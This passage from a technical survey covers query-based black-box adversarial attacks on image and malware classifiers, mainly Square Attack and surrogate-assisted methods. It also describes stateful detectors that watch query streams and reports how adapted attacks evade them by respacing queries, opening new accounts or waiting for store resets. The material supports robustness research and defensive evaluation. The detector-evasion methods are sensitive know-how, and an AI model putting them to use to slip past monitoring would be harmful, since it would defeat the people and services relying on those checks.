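On a linear loss, one of the two moves must help unless the slope is exactly zero. A step therefore takes 1.5 queries on average and nearly always makes progress. The difficulty is that small steps use the perturbation budget badly. After $k$ accepted steps of length $s$ at right angles, the perturbation has an $\ell_2$ size of $s\sqrt{k}$. With $s = 0.2$ and an $\ell_2$ budget of 5, the attack reaches the edge of the budget after 625 steps, or about 940 queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528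 directions. If SimBA draws from them at random, the average cosine between its total movement and the true gradient is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{625}{150{,}528}} \approx 0.064$$

Halving the step length doubles this limit but takes four times as many queries. A common version of SimBA improves its odds of success by changing the image in smooth wave patterns instead of single pixels, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients.

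SimBA also can't undo a poor step, because no later direction overlaps with it. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that SimBA's success rate stopped rising once its perturbations reached the edge of the budget.

### Square Attack: large changes at the edge of the budget

Square Attack starts at the edge of the perturbation budget and stays there. Its $\ell_\infty$ version works as follows:

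1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, add either $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ at random. Query the result.
2. Pick a square patch at a random position and a random sign for each colour channel. Set every value in the patch to its original value plus or minus $\varepsilon$, according to the sign for its channel.
3. Query the new image. Keep the patch if the margin loss is lower than the best so far, and discard it otherwise.
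4. Repeat from step 2, with smaller patches as the attack goes on, until the loss falls below zero or the queries run out.

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, a red value that starts at 0.40 is always 0.35 or 0.45 during the attack. Only very dark or very bright values can change by less than $\varepsilon$, because the attack clips them to the valid range.

In the main ImageNet tests the first patch covers 5% of the pixels. An image of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and 5% of that is about 2,509. A square with that area is $\sqrt{2{,}509} \approx 50$ pixels wide. The attack halves the area eight times over a run of 10,000 queries, which gives these widths:

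| Queries | Patch width in pixels |
|---|---|
| up to 10 | 50 |
| 10 to 50 | 35 |
| 50 to 200 | 25 |
| 200 to 1,000 | 18 |
| 1,000 to 2,000 | 13 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 9 |
| 4,000 to 6,000 | 6 |
| 6,000 to 8,000 | 4 |
| 8,000 to 10,000 | 3 |

The schedule scales with the query cap. After 800 queries, an attack capped at 10,000 uses patches 18 pixels wide, while one capped at 1,000 uses patches 3 pixels wide. The success rate at 1,000 queries therefore differs between a run capped at 1,000 and the first 1,000 queries of a run capped at 10,000.

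The $\ell_2$ version can't set each value independently, because the norm limit applies to all the changes together. It picks two windows in the image, erases the perturbation in one, and uses the freed budget for a stronger pattern in the other. This moves the perturbation around the image while keeping its $\ell_2$ norm at the limit.

### Why patches work

The first layer of a convolutional network slides a small filter across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. A perturbation can change that sum most if it covers the whole area under the filter. Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that, for a given number of changed pixels, a square fully covers the most filter positions. With a 7 by 7 filter and 2,500 changed pixels, a 50 by 50 patch contains $44^2 = 1{,}936$ complete filter positions, and a 25 by 100 strip contains 1,786. The same number of pixels scattered at random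 would almost certainly contain none.

Giving the whole patch one sign per channel matters more. Suppose the loss has the same slope at all 2,500 pixels. Shifting them all in the same direction changes the loss by 2,500 units, while giving each pixel an independent random sign changes it by only about 40, because most of the shifts cancel. Real gradients vary across a patch, but they are similar enough between neighbouring pixels that a shared sign still changes the loss more.

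Staying at the edge of the $\ell_\infty$ budget saves queries because a linear loss is lowest at a corner, where every value has changed by the full $\varepsilon$. The same reasoning applies to the sign steps of NES. Flipping a patch from $+\varepsilon$ to $-\varepsilon$ moves each value by $2\varepsilon$ in one query, while an attack that moved the same values by $\varepsilon/10$ at a time would need 20 accepted moves.

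Andriushchenko and colleagues tested these choices separately on 1,000 ImageNet images, against an undefended ResNet-50 with $\varepsilon = 0.05$. Every version succeeded on every image, so the averages cover the same images.

| Shape of the change | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | independent | stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered pixels | one per channel | stripes | 339 | 53 |
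| Square | independent | stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | one per channel | stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | one per channel | random signs | 91 | 26 |
| Square | one per channel | stripes | 73 | 11 |

Most of the reduction in queries comes from grouping the changed pixels and giving them the same sign. The exact shape and the starting pattern matter less, although starting with stripes more than halves the median number of queries. This experiment is better evidence for the design than the filter argument, which concerns only the largest possible effect on the first layer.

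A convergence proof exists, but only for a version with independent signs, on a smooth loss without a perturbation budget. It doesn't extend to the attack people use. If the gradient alternated in sign from pixel to pixel like a chessboard, its effect would cancel over every patch with an even width, and the attacker would learn nothing about the gradient from those patches.

### Results with the same query cap

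The next table gives success rates and mean query counts for untargeted attacks on three undefended ImageNet networks. Each attack was limited to 10,000 queries and to a perturbation of 0.05 in $\ell_\infty$ norm or 5 in $\ell_2$ norm. The means include only successful attacks.

| Norm | Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | Bandits | 96.6%, 957 | 98.6%, 727 | 98.0%, 394 |
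| $\ell_\infty$ | Square Attack | 99.7%, 197 | 100%, 73 | 100%, 31 |
| $\ell_2$ | Bandits | 90.2%, 1,486 | 93.2%, 939 | 89.8%, 511 |
| $\ell_2$ | SimBA | 64.5%, 651 | 87.3%, 582 | 92.1%, 452 |
| $\ell_2$ | Square Attack | 92.9%, 1,100 | 99.3%, 616 | 99.2%, 377 |

Under $\ell_\infty$, Square Attack used about a fifth as many queries as Bandits on Inception-v3, a tenth as many on ResNet-50 and a thirteenth as many on VGG16, and it succeeded more often on all three. Its median query count on VGG16 was one, so the initial random stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

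On the Inception-v3 images that all three attacks broke under $\ell_2$, Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647. SimBA appears more efficient in its overall average because it failed on more than a third of the images, and that average excludes the hard ones.

The comparison also corrects an earlier result. The Bandits code selected images to attack by running the networks on raw pixel values, although the networks had been trained on values rescaled to a standard mean and spread. After the fix, the failure rate of Bandits on VGG16 under $\ell_2$ was 10.2%, compared with the 17.2% that Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry had reported. NES had failed on 11.6% in their test, so its apparent lead over Bandits on that network may have come from the bug, unless the bug also raised the NES figure.

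Square Attack's low query counts depend on a large perturbation budget. When the budget was reduced from 0.05 to 4/255 (about 0.016), the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 rose from 73 to 652, though the attack still succeeded on 99.7% of images.

Targeted attacks also take many more queries. On Inception-v3, with a cap of 100,000 queries under $\ell_\infty$, Square Attack succeeded on every image with a mean of 4,584 queries, while Bandits succeeded on 92.5% with a mean of 25,341. Andriushchenko and colleagues dropped the margin loss for these tests because it wasted queries. They suspect that the strongest rival class kept changing, so successive patches worked against each other. Under $\ell_2$, with a cap of 60,000 queries, Square Attack had the lowest success rate, 66.5%, compared with 74.5% for SimBA and 75.5% for Bandits.

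### Defended models

Random search works on some defences that defeat gradient attacks because a patch moves each value by up to $2\varepsilon$, often far enough to cross a plateau where the gradient is zero. Widely spaced queries worked on the staircase loss for the same reason. The table compares robust accuracy under gradient attacks and under Square Attack.

| Defended model | Test | Gradient attack | Square Attack |
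|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 88.13% | 88.25% |
| TRADES | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 93.33% | 92.58% |
| Adversarial training for $\ell_\infty$ | MNIST, $\ell_2$ 2.0 | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| Logit squeezing | MNIST, $\ell_\infty$ 0.3 | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| Logit squeezing | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | 1.7% | 7.2% |
| Post-averaging | CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 88.4% | 15.8% |
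| Post-averaging | ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | 76.1% | 0.4% |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training, and logit squeezing penalises large logits during training. Post-averaging classifies many randomly shifted copies of the image and averages the results.

The first two rows compare Square Attack with the best published results on two heavily studied networks. It did slightly better on TRADES and slightly worse on the other. But it ran 50 times per image with 20,000 queries each time, so an image that survived could take up to a million queries, which a real service would probably not allow.

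The large gap in the third row came from a single run of 10,000 queries, whereas the gradient attack had 100 random restarts. In the same test, Bandits left 80.1% accuracy, SimBA 87.6% and SignHunter 95.9%. SignHunter changes every value by a fixed amount, which suits the $\ell_\infty$ norm but covers only a small part of the perturbations that an $\ell_2$ budget allows. A tester who had tried only those three black-box attacks would have taken their failure as support for the gradient result.

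Against logit squeezing on MNIST, a single run of the gradient attack left robust accuracy at 70.6%, and the attack needed 10,000 restarts per image to lower it to 5.0%. A single run of Square Attack with up to 20,000 queries lowered it to 2.6%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient attack with 100 restarts was stronger and found adversarial examples that Square Attack missed.

### AutoAttack and its 5,000 queries

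Croce and Hein included Square Attack in AutoAttack, the test suite they published in 2020, because it does not use gradients and needs little tuning. The other three attacks in the standard suite follow gradients, so one form of gradient masking could defeat all three. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. Andriushchenko and colleagues report that in AutoAttack's evaluation, Square Attack did better than the gradient attacks on all nine MNIST models.

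AutoAttack runs Square Attack once per image, with 5,000 queries. That is enough to expose the kind of failure in the post-averaging rows, where the gradient attack missed most of the adversarial examples. It is a much weaker check on the last few points of robust accuracy, because an image that survives 5,000 queries may still be misclassified after 6,000. On TRADES, Square Attack improved the record by 0.75 percentage points, with a query limit 200 times as high.

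AutoAttack's robust accuracy also doesn't estimate what a black-box attacker could do with 5,000 queries. On most adversarially trained networks, the gradient attacks find nearly all the adversarial examples, so the final figure mainly measures robustness against an attacker who has the model. Estimating the threat from a query-limited attacker requires Square Attack's own success rate on all the images, not just those left over from the gradient attacks.

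### Surrogates as starting points and directions

Square Attack starts with no information about the target except that it probably processes images like other networks. An attacker with a surrogate model can start with much more. The simplest way to use the surrogate is to try a transfer attack first and, if that fails, continue the search from the image the transfer attack produced.

A surrogate can also supply directions. Suppose its gradient has a cosine of only 0.1 with the target's gradient on a 224 by 224 colour image. By the formula for random directions, an attacker estimating the gradient from scores alone would need

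$$n \approx \frac{0.1^2}{1 - 0.1^2} \times 150{,}529 \approx 1{,}520$$

directions to do as well. At two queries each, that is about 3,000 queries for every step of the attack. The surrogate's gradient costs no queries at all, and the attacker can check with two whether it points the right way.

Published attacks use this advantage in several ways:

- P-RGF, short for prior-guided random gradient-free, estimates the target's gradient from random directions that lean towards the surrogate's gradient.
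- Subspace Attack restricts the random directions to combinations of several surrogates' gradients. With ten surrogates, the attacker has ten slopes to measure instead of 150,528.
- BASES builds each candidate offline against a weighted group of surrogates, then uses the target's answer to adjust the weights.
- TREMBA trains a generator on surrogates to turn a short list of numbers into a perturbation. It then searches over that list with NES, instead of over the pixels.

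The usual attack categories can hide the use of surrogate models. *Back in Black* defines score-based attacks as needing no surrogate, yet it includes P-RGF and TREMBA, both of which use one. A table that sorts attacks only by what the target returns can therefore group attackers who have several trained networks with attackers who have none.

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues ran 988 evaluations of score-based attacks under common conditions. Square Attack was the best random-search attack. MCG, a surrogate-assisted attack, was the best overall, with P-RGF close behind. Surrogate-assisted attacks as a group used the fewest queries and kept high success rates even when the perturbation budget was very small. The best label-only attack, CISA, also used a surrogate. They found that most score-based attacks before 2022 had improved either the success rate or the query count, and that surrogate-assisted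 attacks then improved both.

The choice of test images had little effect on the overall results. Across five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet images, with one image per class, the ranking of the attacks stayed the same and the averages barely changed. Individual images varied much more. Some withstood every attack or required a very large number of queries, and these lay far from the decision boundary. Results also depended on the type of network, even without a defence. The newer ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16 generally required more queries per unit of success than ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so query counts measured on the older networks are likely to be too low for newer ones.

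### Adversarially trained targets

Most of these query reductions were measured on undefended networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested how much of the reduction remains against good defences by attacking nine defended ImageNet networks with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 4/255, using 5,000 images.

Using undefended surrogates, BASES succeeded on 81.1% of images and TREMBA on 89.6% against an undefended ResNet-50. Against a ResNet-50 with standard adversarial training, their success rates fell to 2.8% and 3.6%, while Square Attack reached 16.1%. Square Attack's drop is hard to judge because the paper reports a 79% success rate both for the undefended network and for a test with a larger perturbation budget and twice the queries.

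The table gives success rates on five of the defended networks. The first three had standard adversarial training, and the last two had a stronger version with more data augmentation and pretraining.

| Target | AutoAttack | Square Attack | TREMBA | BASES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 20.6% | 4.1% | 2.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 43.8% | 16.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 42.9% | 15.1% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
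| ConvNeXt-L | 26.0% | 8.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Swin-L | 26.0% | 8.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

The columns don't have equal budgets. Square Attack had 1,000 queries per image and TREMBA about 4,000, while BASES adjusted its weights only 20 times. The low figures for BASES could therefore partly reflect its small budget. A small budget can't explain TREMBA's low figures, because it succeeded less than a quarter as often as Square Attack with about four times as many queries.

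Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the attack budget on the ResNet-50 to try to rule out too small a budget as the reason for the low success rates. TREMBA's success rate rose only to 5.2%. BASES stayed below 3%, but its extra budget went to gradient steps on the surrogates rather than queries to the target, so the test doesn't show what more queries would have achieved. They did not quadruple Square Attack's budget at 4/255. AutoAttack's results show that at least 43.8% of the images had adversarial examples within the perturbation limit, so Square Attack at 1,000 queries missed well over half of those images. Concluding from this evidence that the defended network is safe from black-box attacks would repeat the mistake of stopping too soon.

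The choice of surrogates explains much of the collapse. Adversarial training changes a network's gradients, and the gradients of defended targets were closer to those of defended surrogates than to those of undefended ones, even across quite different architectures. Using surrogates trained like the target restored some of the saving. When BASES used surrogates that included an adversarially trained Swin-B, its success rate on Swin-L rose from 1.3% to 12.6%, higher than Square Attack's 8.7% and with far fewer queries. The attacker had an unusually good surrogate in this test, though, because the Swin-B was a smaller version of the target, trained by the same research group with the same method.

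On the undefended ResNet-50, the same change to defended surrogates lowered BASES's success rate from 81.1% to 17.9%. An attacker who doesn't know how the target was trained would have to prepare both defended and undefended surrogates and use some queries to find out which work.

Djilani and colleagues conclude that robustness against AutoAttack is a reasonable guide to robustness against black-box attacks. Their results broadly support this, but one defence, which combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one, is a clear exception. Among the nine defences, AutoAttack had its lowest success rate against this one (25.5%), but BASES with ordinary surrogates had its highest (4.8%), probably because those surrogates resembled the defence's ordinary network.

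## 2019 to 2026: detectors that watch the stream of queries

A good surrogate reduces the number of queries, but an attack guided by the target's answers usually still sends many slightly different copies of one image, which ordinary users rarely do. A stateful detector looks for these near-duplicates, so the service can intervene before the attack succeeds, even if no single query looks suspicious.

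In 2019, Chen and colleagues proposed detecting attacks by monitoring the stream of queries. They argued that keeping a model private lets the defender see the queries an attacker uses to search for an adversarial example, and that earlier defences had ignored this advantage.

### The parts of a stateful detector

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes the parts these detectors have in common. A feature extractor turns each query into a compact description, and a store holds the descriptions of earlier queries. The detector measures the distance between each new description and the stored ones. If the distance falls below a threshold, the queries "collide", and the service rejects the new query or closes the account.

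In the detector by Chen and colleagues, the feature extractor is a neural network that turns an image into a short list of numbers $e$. They trained it on two kinds of image pairs, one with an image and an altered copy of it ($e_i$ and $e_p$), the other with two unrelated images ($e_j$ and $e_n$). Training minimises

$$\|e_i - e_p\|_2^2 + \max\left(0,\; m^2 - \|e_j - e_n\|_2^2\right)$$

The first term penalizes distance between the altered copy and the original, and the second penalizes unrelated images that are less than $m$ apart. The detector compares descriptions because Chen and colleagues found that attackers could evade the simpler method of comparing pixels, since a slight rotation changes almost every pixel while the picture looks the same. Descriptions also take less space to store than images and retain less of the users' data.

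For each new query, the detector averages its distances to the 50 nearest stored queries from the same account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. The service can close the account at once, or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm.

Feng and colleagues compared four detectors:

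| Detector | Store | Features | Compares each query with | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' detector | one per account | neural network | 50 nearest queries | closes the account |
| Blacklight | shared by all accounts | hashes of pixel values | nearest query | rejects the query |
| PIHA | shared by all accounts | perceptual hash | nearest query | rejects the query |
| IIoT-SDA | one per account | neural network | 11 nearest queries | rejects the query |

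A perceptual hash is a short code that is similar for images that look alike. IIoT-SDA protects a malware classifier for industrial devices, and the other three protect image classifiers.

### Blacklight's fingerprints and shared store

Storing queries separately for each account is little help if attackers can open many accounts. In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that they can, so their detector compares each query with those from every user. It rejects suspicious queries but leaves the accounts open.

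Blacklight sorts pixel values, which range from 0 to 255, into bins 50 levels wide. It then hashes runs of consecutive values, 20 long for CIFAR-10 and 50 long for ImageNet. Each hash is a code that changes completely if any part of the run changes, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from it. Blacklight keeps 50 of these hashes as the image's fingerprint, and two images collide when about half of their hashes match. Looking up a hash takes about the same time however many queries are stored, so the method can handle millions of images.

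Binning removes most small changes. The four pixels in the opening section had values of 100, 120, 140 and 160, which fall into bins 2, 2, 2 and 3. The attacker's changed values of 104, 116, 144 and 156 fall into the same bins and so produce the same hash. In its original ImageNet tests, NES measured slopes with random changes of about a quarter of a brightness level. Such a change moves a value into another bin only about 0.4% of the time, so about 82% of the 50-value runs keep their hash, far more than Blacklight needs to recognise the image.

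Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks, including two versions of NES, the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump. Blacklight usually detected an attack within two to six queries. Detecting the Boundary Attack took just under 40 queries on average, because that attack starts from a different image. Blacklight flagged more than 90% of the queries in every attack except the Boundary Attack. The 2019 detector flagged under 2%, because it clears its store after each detection and has to start again.

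### Why the detectors looked secure

In the standard test, as Feng and colleagues describe it, an attack runs until it succeeds, uses up its queries or has one query rejected. When they repeated this test against Blacklight on three image datasets, all six of their attacks had a 0% success rate. The cap was 100,000 queries per image, but a run that ends at the first rejection may last only a handful. The test therefore measures how soon the detector notices an attack, not what the attacker could achieve with the rest of the budget.

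Li and colleagues also tested attackers who kept querying after a rejection. The attackers' success rate was 0% against Blacklight and 78% to 100% against the 2019 detector. Li and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knew the exact gradient at every step and therefore needed very few queries. Blacklight detected all of the attacks modelled on Carlini and Wagner's method and 81% of those modelled on projected gradient descent.

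The detectors had also withstood query blinding, a countermeasure that Chen and colleagues devised to test their own design. The attacker alters each query at random, for example by rotating it slightly, and tries to infer what the service would have returned for the unaltered image. An alteration large enough to hide the query also makes the answer useless. When Feng and colleagues tried query blinding against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, five of the six attacks succeeded on at most 1% of images. The sixth, Square Attack, succeeded on 33% after an average of two queries, so nearly all of its successes came from its opening guesses.

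The store can't grow forever, and Li and colleagues expected services to clear it every day or two. According to Feng and colleagues, Li's group estimated that an attacker who waited for each daily reset would need about three years to complete the fastest successful attack. The time depends heavily on the attack. Square Attack needed an average of 73 queries on an undefended ResNet-50, which would take just over five weeks at two undetected queries a day.

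### The same query cap with adapted attacks

Feng and colleagues started from the fact that a rejection reveals that a query was too close to an earlier one, much as a label reveals which side of the decision boundary an image is on. An attacker can therefore use rejections to learn how different the queries have to be to avoid rejection, without knowing which detector the service uses or even whether it uses one.

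They adapted six attacks on this principle and ran each on 100 inputs, with the detectors active throughout. The cap of 100,000 queries and the perturbation budgets were the same as in the standard test. Each cell in the table gives the success rate in the standard test, the success rate after adaptation, and the mean number of queries in successful adapted attacks.

| Attack | Blacklight, CIFAR-10 | Blacklight, ImageNet | PIHA, ImageNet | IIoT-SDA, malware |
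|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES (targeted) | 0% → 99%, 1,540 | 0% → 100%, 10,551 | 14% → 92%, 8,578 | 10% → 97%, 3,924 |
| Square Attack | 0% → 93%, 218 | 0% → 84%, 173 | 28% → 87%, 203 | 57% → 100%, 615 |
| HopSkipJump (targeted) | 0% → 82%, 1,615 | 0% → 50%, 27,620 | 0% → 91%, 29,998 | 0% → 100%, 985 |
| QEBA (targeted) | 0% → 98%, 1,294 | 0% → 50%, 37,924 | 0% → 96%, 22,947 | 0% → 100%, 675 |
| SurFree | 0% → 81%, 145 | 0% → 93%, 1,006 | 0% → 100%, 1,892 | 91% → 98%, 455 |
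| Boundary Attack | 0% → 98%, 3,302 | 0% → 38%, 4,262 | 0% → 46%, 1,278 | 0% → 30%, 398 |

QEBA is a variant of HopSkipJump that draws its random directions from a smaller set of patterns. The rows aren't a ranking of the attacks, because targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones and some attacks use the classifier's scores while others use only its labels.

Since the caps were equal, the higher success rates came from changing how the attacks responded to the detector. In an intermediate test, the attacks continued after a rejection but didn't learn from it. SurFree still succeeded against Blacklight on 79% of CIFAR-10 images, so ending runs at the first rejection had hidden most of Blacklight's weakness to SurFree. NES, HopSkipJump and QEBA stayed at 0% because they estimate gradients from closely spaced queries, which the detector keeps rejecting until the attacker changes the spacing.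 This is consistent with Li and colleagues' tests, in which persistent attackers also failed.

With 100 inputs, a success rate can easily be off by several percentage points. The paper also gives two different success rates for QEBA against Blacklight's default settings on CIFAR-10, 98% and 86%. Neither problem matters much here, because the earlier result was zero.

The detectors did increase the number of queries that attacks needed. NES needed about 900 queries on CIFAR-10 without a detector and 1,540 with one. Choosing settings for an adapted attack took about 1,000 more queries once per dataset. The largest increases were for targeted label-only attacks on ImageNet, where HopSkipJump and QEBA averaged between 22,000 and 38,000 queries. But Feng and colleagues estimated the added cost at no more than about $18 per image. An enforced limit of 10,000 queries would have stopped a typical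 run of either attack.

Attackers can evade the 2019 detector without adapting their search. It compares each query with 50 earlier ones from the same account, so each account can make about 50 queries without being detected. Feng and colleagues ran ordinary attacks and switched to a new account when necessary. NES averaged 861 queries and 18 accounts, while Square Attack averaged 67 queries and two accounts. All six attacks succeeded on at least 98% of images. The service could compare each query with fewer earlier ones, but Chen and colleagues had found that this greatly increases false alarms.

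Feng and colleagues then tried to repair Blacklight by changing the bin width and run length while keeping false alarms at 0.2%, but every adapted attack still succeeded on at least 80% of CIFAR-10 images. Two widely used perceptual hashes did no better, with NES succeeding on 99% and 96% of images. When Blacklight and PIHA ran together, attack success rates ranged from 63% to 95%. Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, which would make rejections harder to recognise. But a user who sent the same unaltered photograph twice might then get a wrong label.

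In a small test on film reviews, Blacklight cut the success rate of a word-substitution attack from 100% to 0%, but an adapted attack brought it back to 78%. The adapted attack changed an average of 20% of the words, enough to alter the meaning of some reviews.

Adaptation also affects comparisons between attacks. In 2026, Liu and colleagues tested their label-only DPAttack against Blacklight, using a randomised version that avoids matching fingerprints. They counted a run as a failure as soon as Blacklight flagged it. Blacklight detected one competing attack in 95% of runs and the others in every run. Most of these attacks had no comparable adaptation, so the result shows that DPAttack can evade Blacklight but not that it searches better than the other attacks.

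### Detection and false alarms

A defender can always catch more attacks by treating less similar queries as collisions, but then more ordinary queries collide too. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) proved limits on what a detector can achieve.

The analysis begins with a simplified detector that rounds each of the $d$ input values to the nearest whole number and flags a query only if all its rounded values match those of an earlier query. Ordinary images cluster around different whole-number points, and the false-alarm rate $\alpha_{fp}$ is the chance that an image rounds to the wrong point. The attacker adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\beta$ to each value.

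For an image exactly on a whole-number point, the noise goes unnoticed by the rounding only if no value moves by more than 0.5. The probability of this is $q = 2\Phi(0.5/\beta) - 1$ for one value and $q^d$ for all of them, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Images elsewhere in the cell are easier to move out of it. The attacker therefore escapes with a probability of at least $(1 - \alpha_{fp})(1 - q^d)$, which limits the detection rate to

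$$\alpha_{det} \le \alpha_{fp} + (1 - \alpha_{fp})\, q^d$$

This bound is tighter than the published one, which uses the probability that every value leaves its cell, although only one needs to. The published bound is valid, but with 3,072 values it is practically 100%.

For a CIFAR-10 image and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the tighter formula caps the detection rate at 82% when $\beta = 0.125$ and at only 0.12% when $\beta = 0.167$. The defender could use larger cells, but then more unrelated images would fall into the same cell. Detection rates don't drop this suddenly in real detectors such as Blacklight, which needs only about half of its hashes to match.

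A second theorem covers a wider class of detectors. It assumes that the distance between two descriptions is always between $K_L$ and $K_U$ times the distance between the images. If $M$ is the average distance between two ordinary images and $\delta$ is the attacker's noise, the theorem is equivalent to

$$\alpha_{det} \le \Pr\left[\|\delta\| \le \frac{K_U}{K_L} \cdot \frac{M}{1 - \alpha_{fp}}\right]$$

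Because $K_U$ is at least as large as $K_L$, this result restricts the detector only when the noise is often longer than the average distance between two unrelated images. Few useful attack queries are that noisy. At realistic false-alarm rates, the theorem is a very weak guide to practical detectors, so the experiments are more informative.

Hooda and colleagues measured false alarms on up to a million images from each of two collections and detection on 100 images. For both Blacklight and PIHA, a higher detection rate always came with more false alarms, and the trade-off worsened as the attacker spread the queries further apart. PIHA did better than Blacklight on small images. On ImageNet, both did badly once the noise had a standard deviation above 0.01.

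Spreading the queries out also makes each step of the attack less effective. Hooda and colleagues found that gradients estimated from more widely spaced queries raised the classification loss less. This helps to explain why adapted attacks succeed but need more queries.

A stricter threshold can add little protection against adapted attacks. When Feng and colleagues raised Blacklight's threshold from 0.5 to 0.7, every adapted attack still succeeded on more than 63% of its targets, while false alarms on about a million images rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. On a service with a million ordinary queries a day, that change would raise the number of wrongly rejected queries from 2,000 to 9,000 a day.

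### Malware detectors

Near-duplicates are a weaker clue in malware detection. *MalProtect* (Rashid and Such, 2023) uses classifiers that represent a program as a list of ones and zeros, each showing whether the program has a certain feature, such as a permission or a call to the operating system. An attacker can't change a feature by a small amount, and the program has to keep working, so attackers often copy features from harmless programs into malicious ones. One step can add many features, so two successive queries may look very different even though the malicious part hasn't changed.

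MalProtect combines several indicators. The first finds the stored query that differs from the new one in the fewest features, and compares that number with the average difference between programs in the training data:

$$S_1 = \frac{\text{average difference} - \text{smallest difference}}{\text{average difference}}$$

As an invented example, suppose two programs differ in 60 features on average. A query that differs from an earlier one in three features scores $57/60 = 0.95$, which is highly suspicious. If the attacker instead adds 70 harmless features in one step, the score falls to $-0.17$ and the detector no longer flags the query.

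A second indicator, designed for that case, counts the features that two queries share, because an attacker must keep those that make the program malicious. If the two queries share 35 features and the average pair of programs shares 20, the score is $(35 - 20)/20 = 0.75$. Other indicators check whether a query has an unusual number of features, and whether a network trained to compress and reconstruct ordinary programs reconstructs the query poorly. A small model, either logistic regression or a neural network, combines all the scores into one decision. The store holds up to 10,000 queries from all users.

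When MalProtect detects an attack, it returns "malware", the same label the classifier gives an unsuccessful query. The attacker therefore gets no clear rejection to learn from. However, a false alarm labels a harmless program as malware.

Rashid and Such report that MalProtect cut the rate at which attacks evaded detection by more than 80% on Android and Windows malware, while three earlier kinds of stateful detector did much worse. They used about 230 malware samples from each of three datasets. In their tests, an attacker with complete knowledge of MalProtect also failed to evade detection at a significant rate, but they designed that attack themselves, and they changed feature lists instead of building working programs. They cite earlier work in which just over 60% of adversarial examples made with similar restrictions still ran as expected.

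### Claims of complete robustness, and replies to them

Three detectors published in 2024 and 2025 reportedly reduced the success rate of the adapted attacks by Feng and colleagues to 0%. GWAD looks for patterns typical of an attack in the differences between consecutive queries. QPA links similar queries into graphs and classifies each graph. *AdvQDet* (2024) fine-tunes CLIP, an image encoder, so that altered copies of an image keep similar embeddings even when an attacker tries to separate them. Across five datasets and seven attacks, it reports an average detection rate of 97% within three queries and 99% within five.

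In *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Ali, Azad and colleagues tested all three claims with Square Attack and a new attack called DazzlePatch. DazzlePatch surrounds the centre of the target image with a different photograph in each query, so that successive queries look less alike. They tested GWAD on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and the other two on 200 ImageNet images. All limits are in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, and the success rates include images broken in earlier runs.

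| Detector | Perturbation budget | Runs per image | Square Attack | DazzlePatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | 0.01 | 1 | 63.8% | not tested |
| GWAD | 0.05 | 1 | over 99% | not tested |
| QPA | 0.05 | 1 | 59.5% | 34.5% |
| QPA | 0.05 | 5 | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| QPA | raised to 0.09 | 15 | 96.0% | 87.5% |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 1 | 14.0% | 21.0% |
| AdvQDet | 0.05 | 10 | 24.5% | 39.0% |
| AdvQDet | raised to 0.09 | 22 | 49.0% | 75.5% |

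Ali and colleagues defeated GWAD with the ordinary version of Square Attack. They used the attack's $\ell_\infty$ form, whereas GWAD's original tests had limited only the $\ell_2$ size of the perturbation. In the run with a budget of 0.01, 63.7% of the images also met GWAD's original $\ell_2$ limit, so a looser limit doesn't explain the failure.

The choice of norm also affected Square Attack's success against QPA. The $\ell_2$ version succeeded on 1.0% of images and the ordinary $\ell_\infty$ version on 32.5%, even though QPA flagged about 98% of the queries. The figures in the table come from a version that changes many patches at once. That version had a higher success rate than DazzlePatch in every test of QPA, but QPA flagged many more of its queries.

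The evidence against AdvQDet is weaker. The 75.5% success rate comes from 22 runs, during which Ali and colleagues raised the perturbation budget from 0.05 to 0.07 and then 0.09. AdvQDet's own tests used 0.05, and at that budget DazzlePatch succeeded on 21.0% of images in one run and 39.0% in ten. Each run allowed 700 queries per image, so ten runs allowed up to 7,000. Repeating the attack also depends on the service clearing its store between runs. If it does so daily, ten runs would take more than a week.

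AdvQDet flagged all but about two of Square Attack's 700 queries in each run, so most of the attack's successes must have come from guesses in the first few images it sent. A detector that looks for repetition can't stop an attack that succeeds on its first query. The adapted version of Square Attack by Feng and colleagues did fail, as claimed, because AdvQDet flagged every query after the first three, before the attack could gain any useful information.

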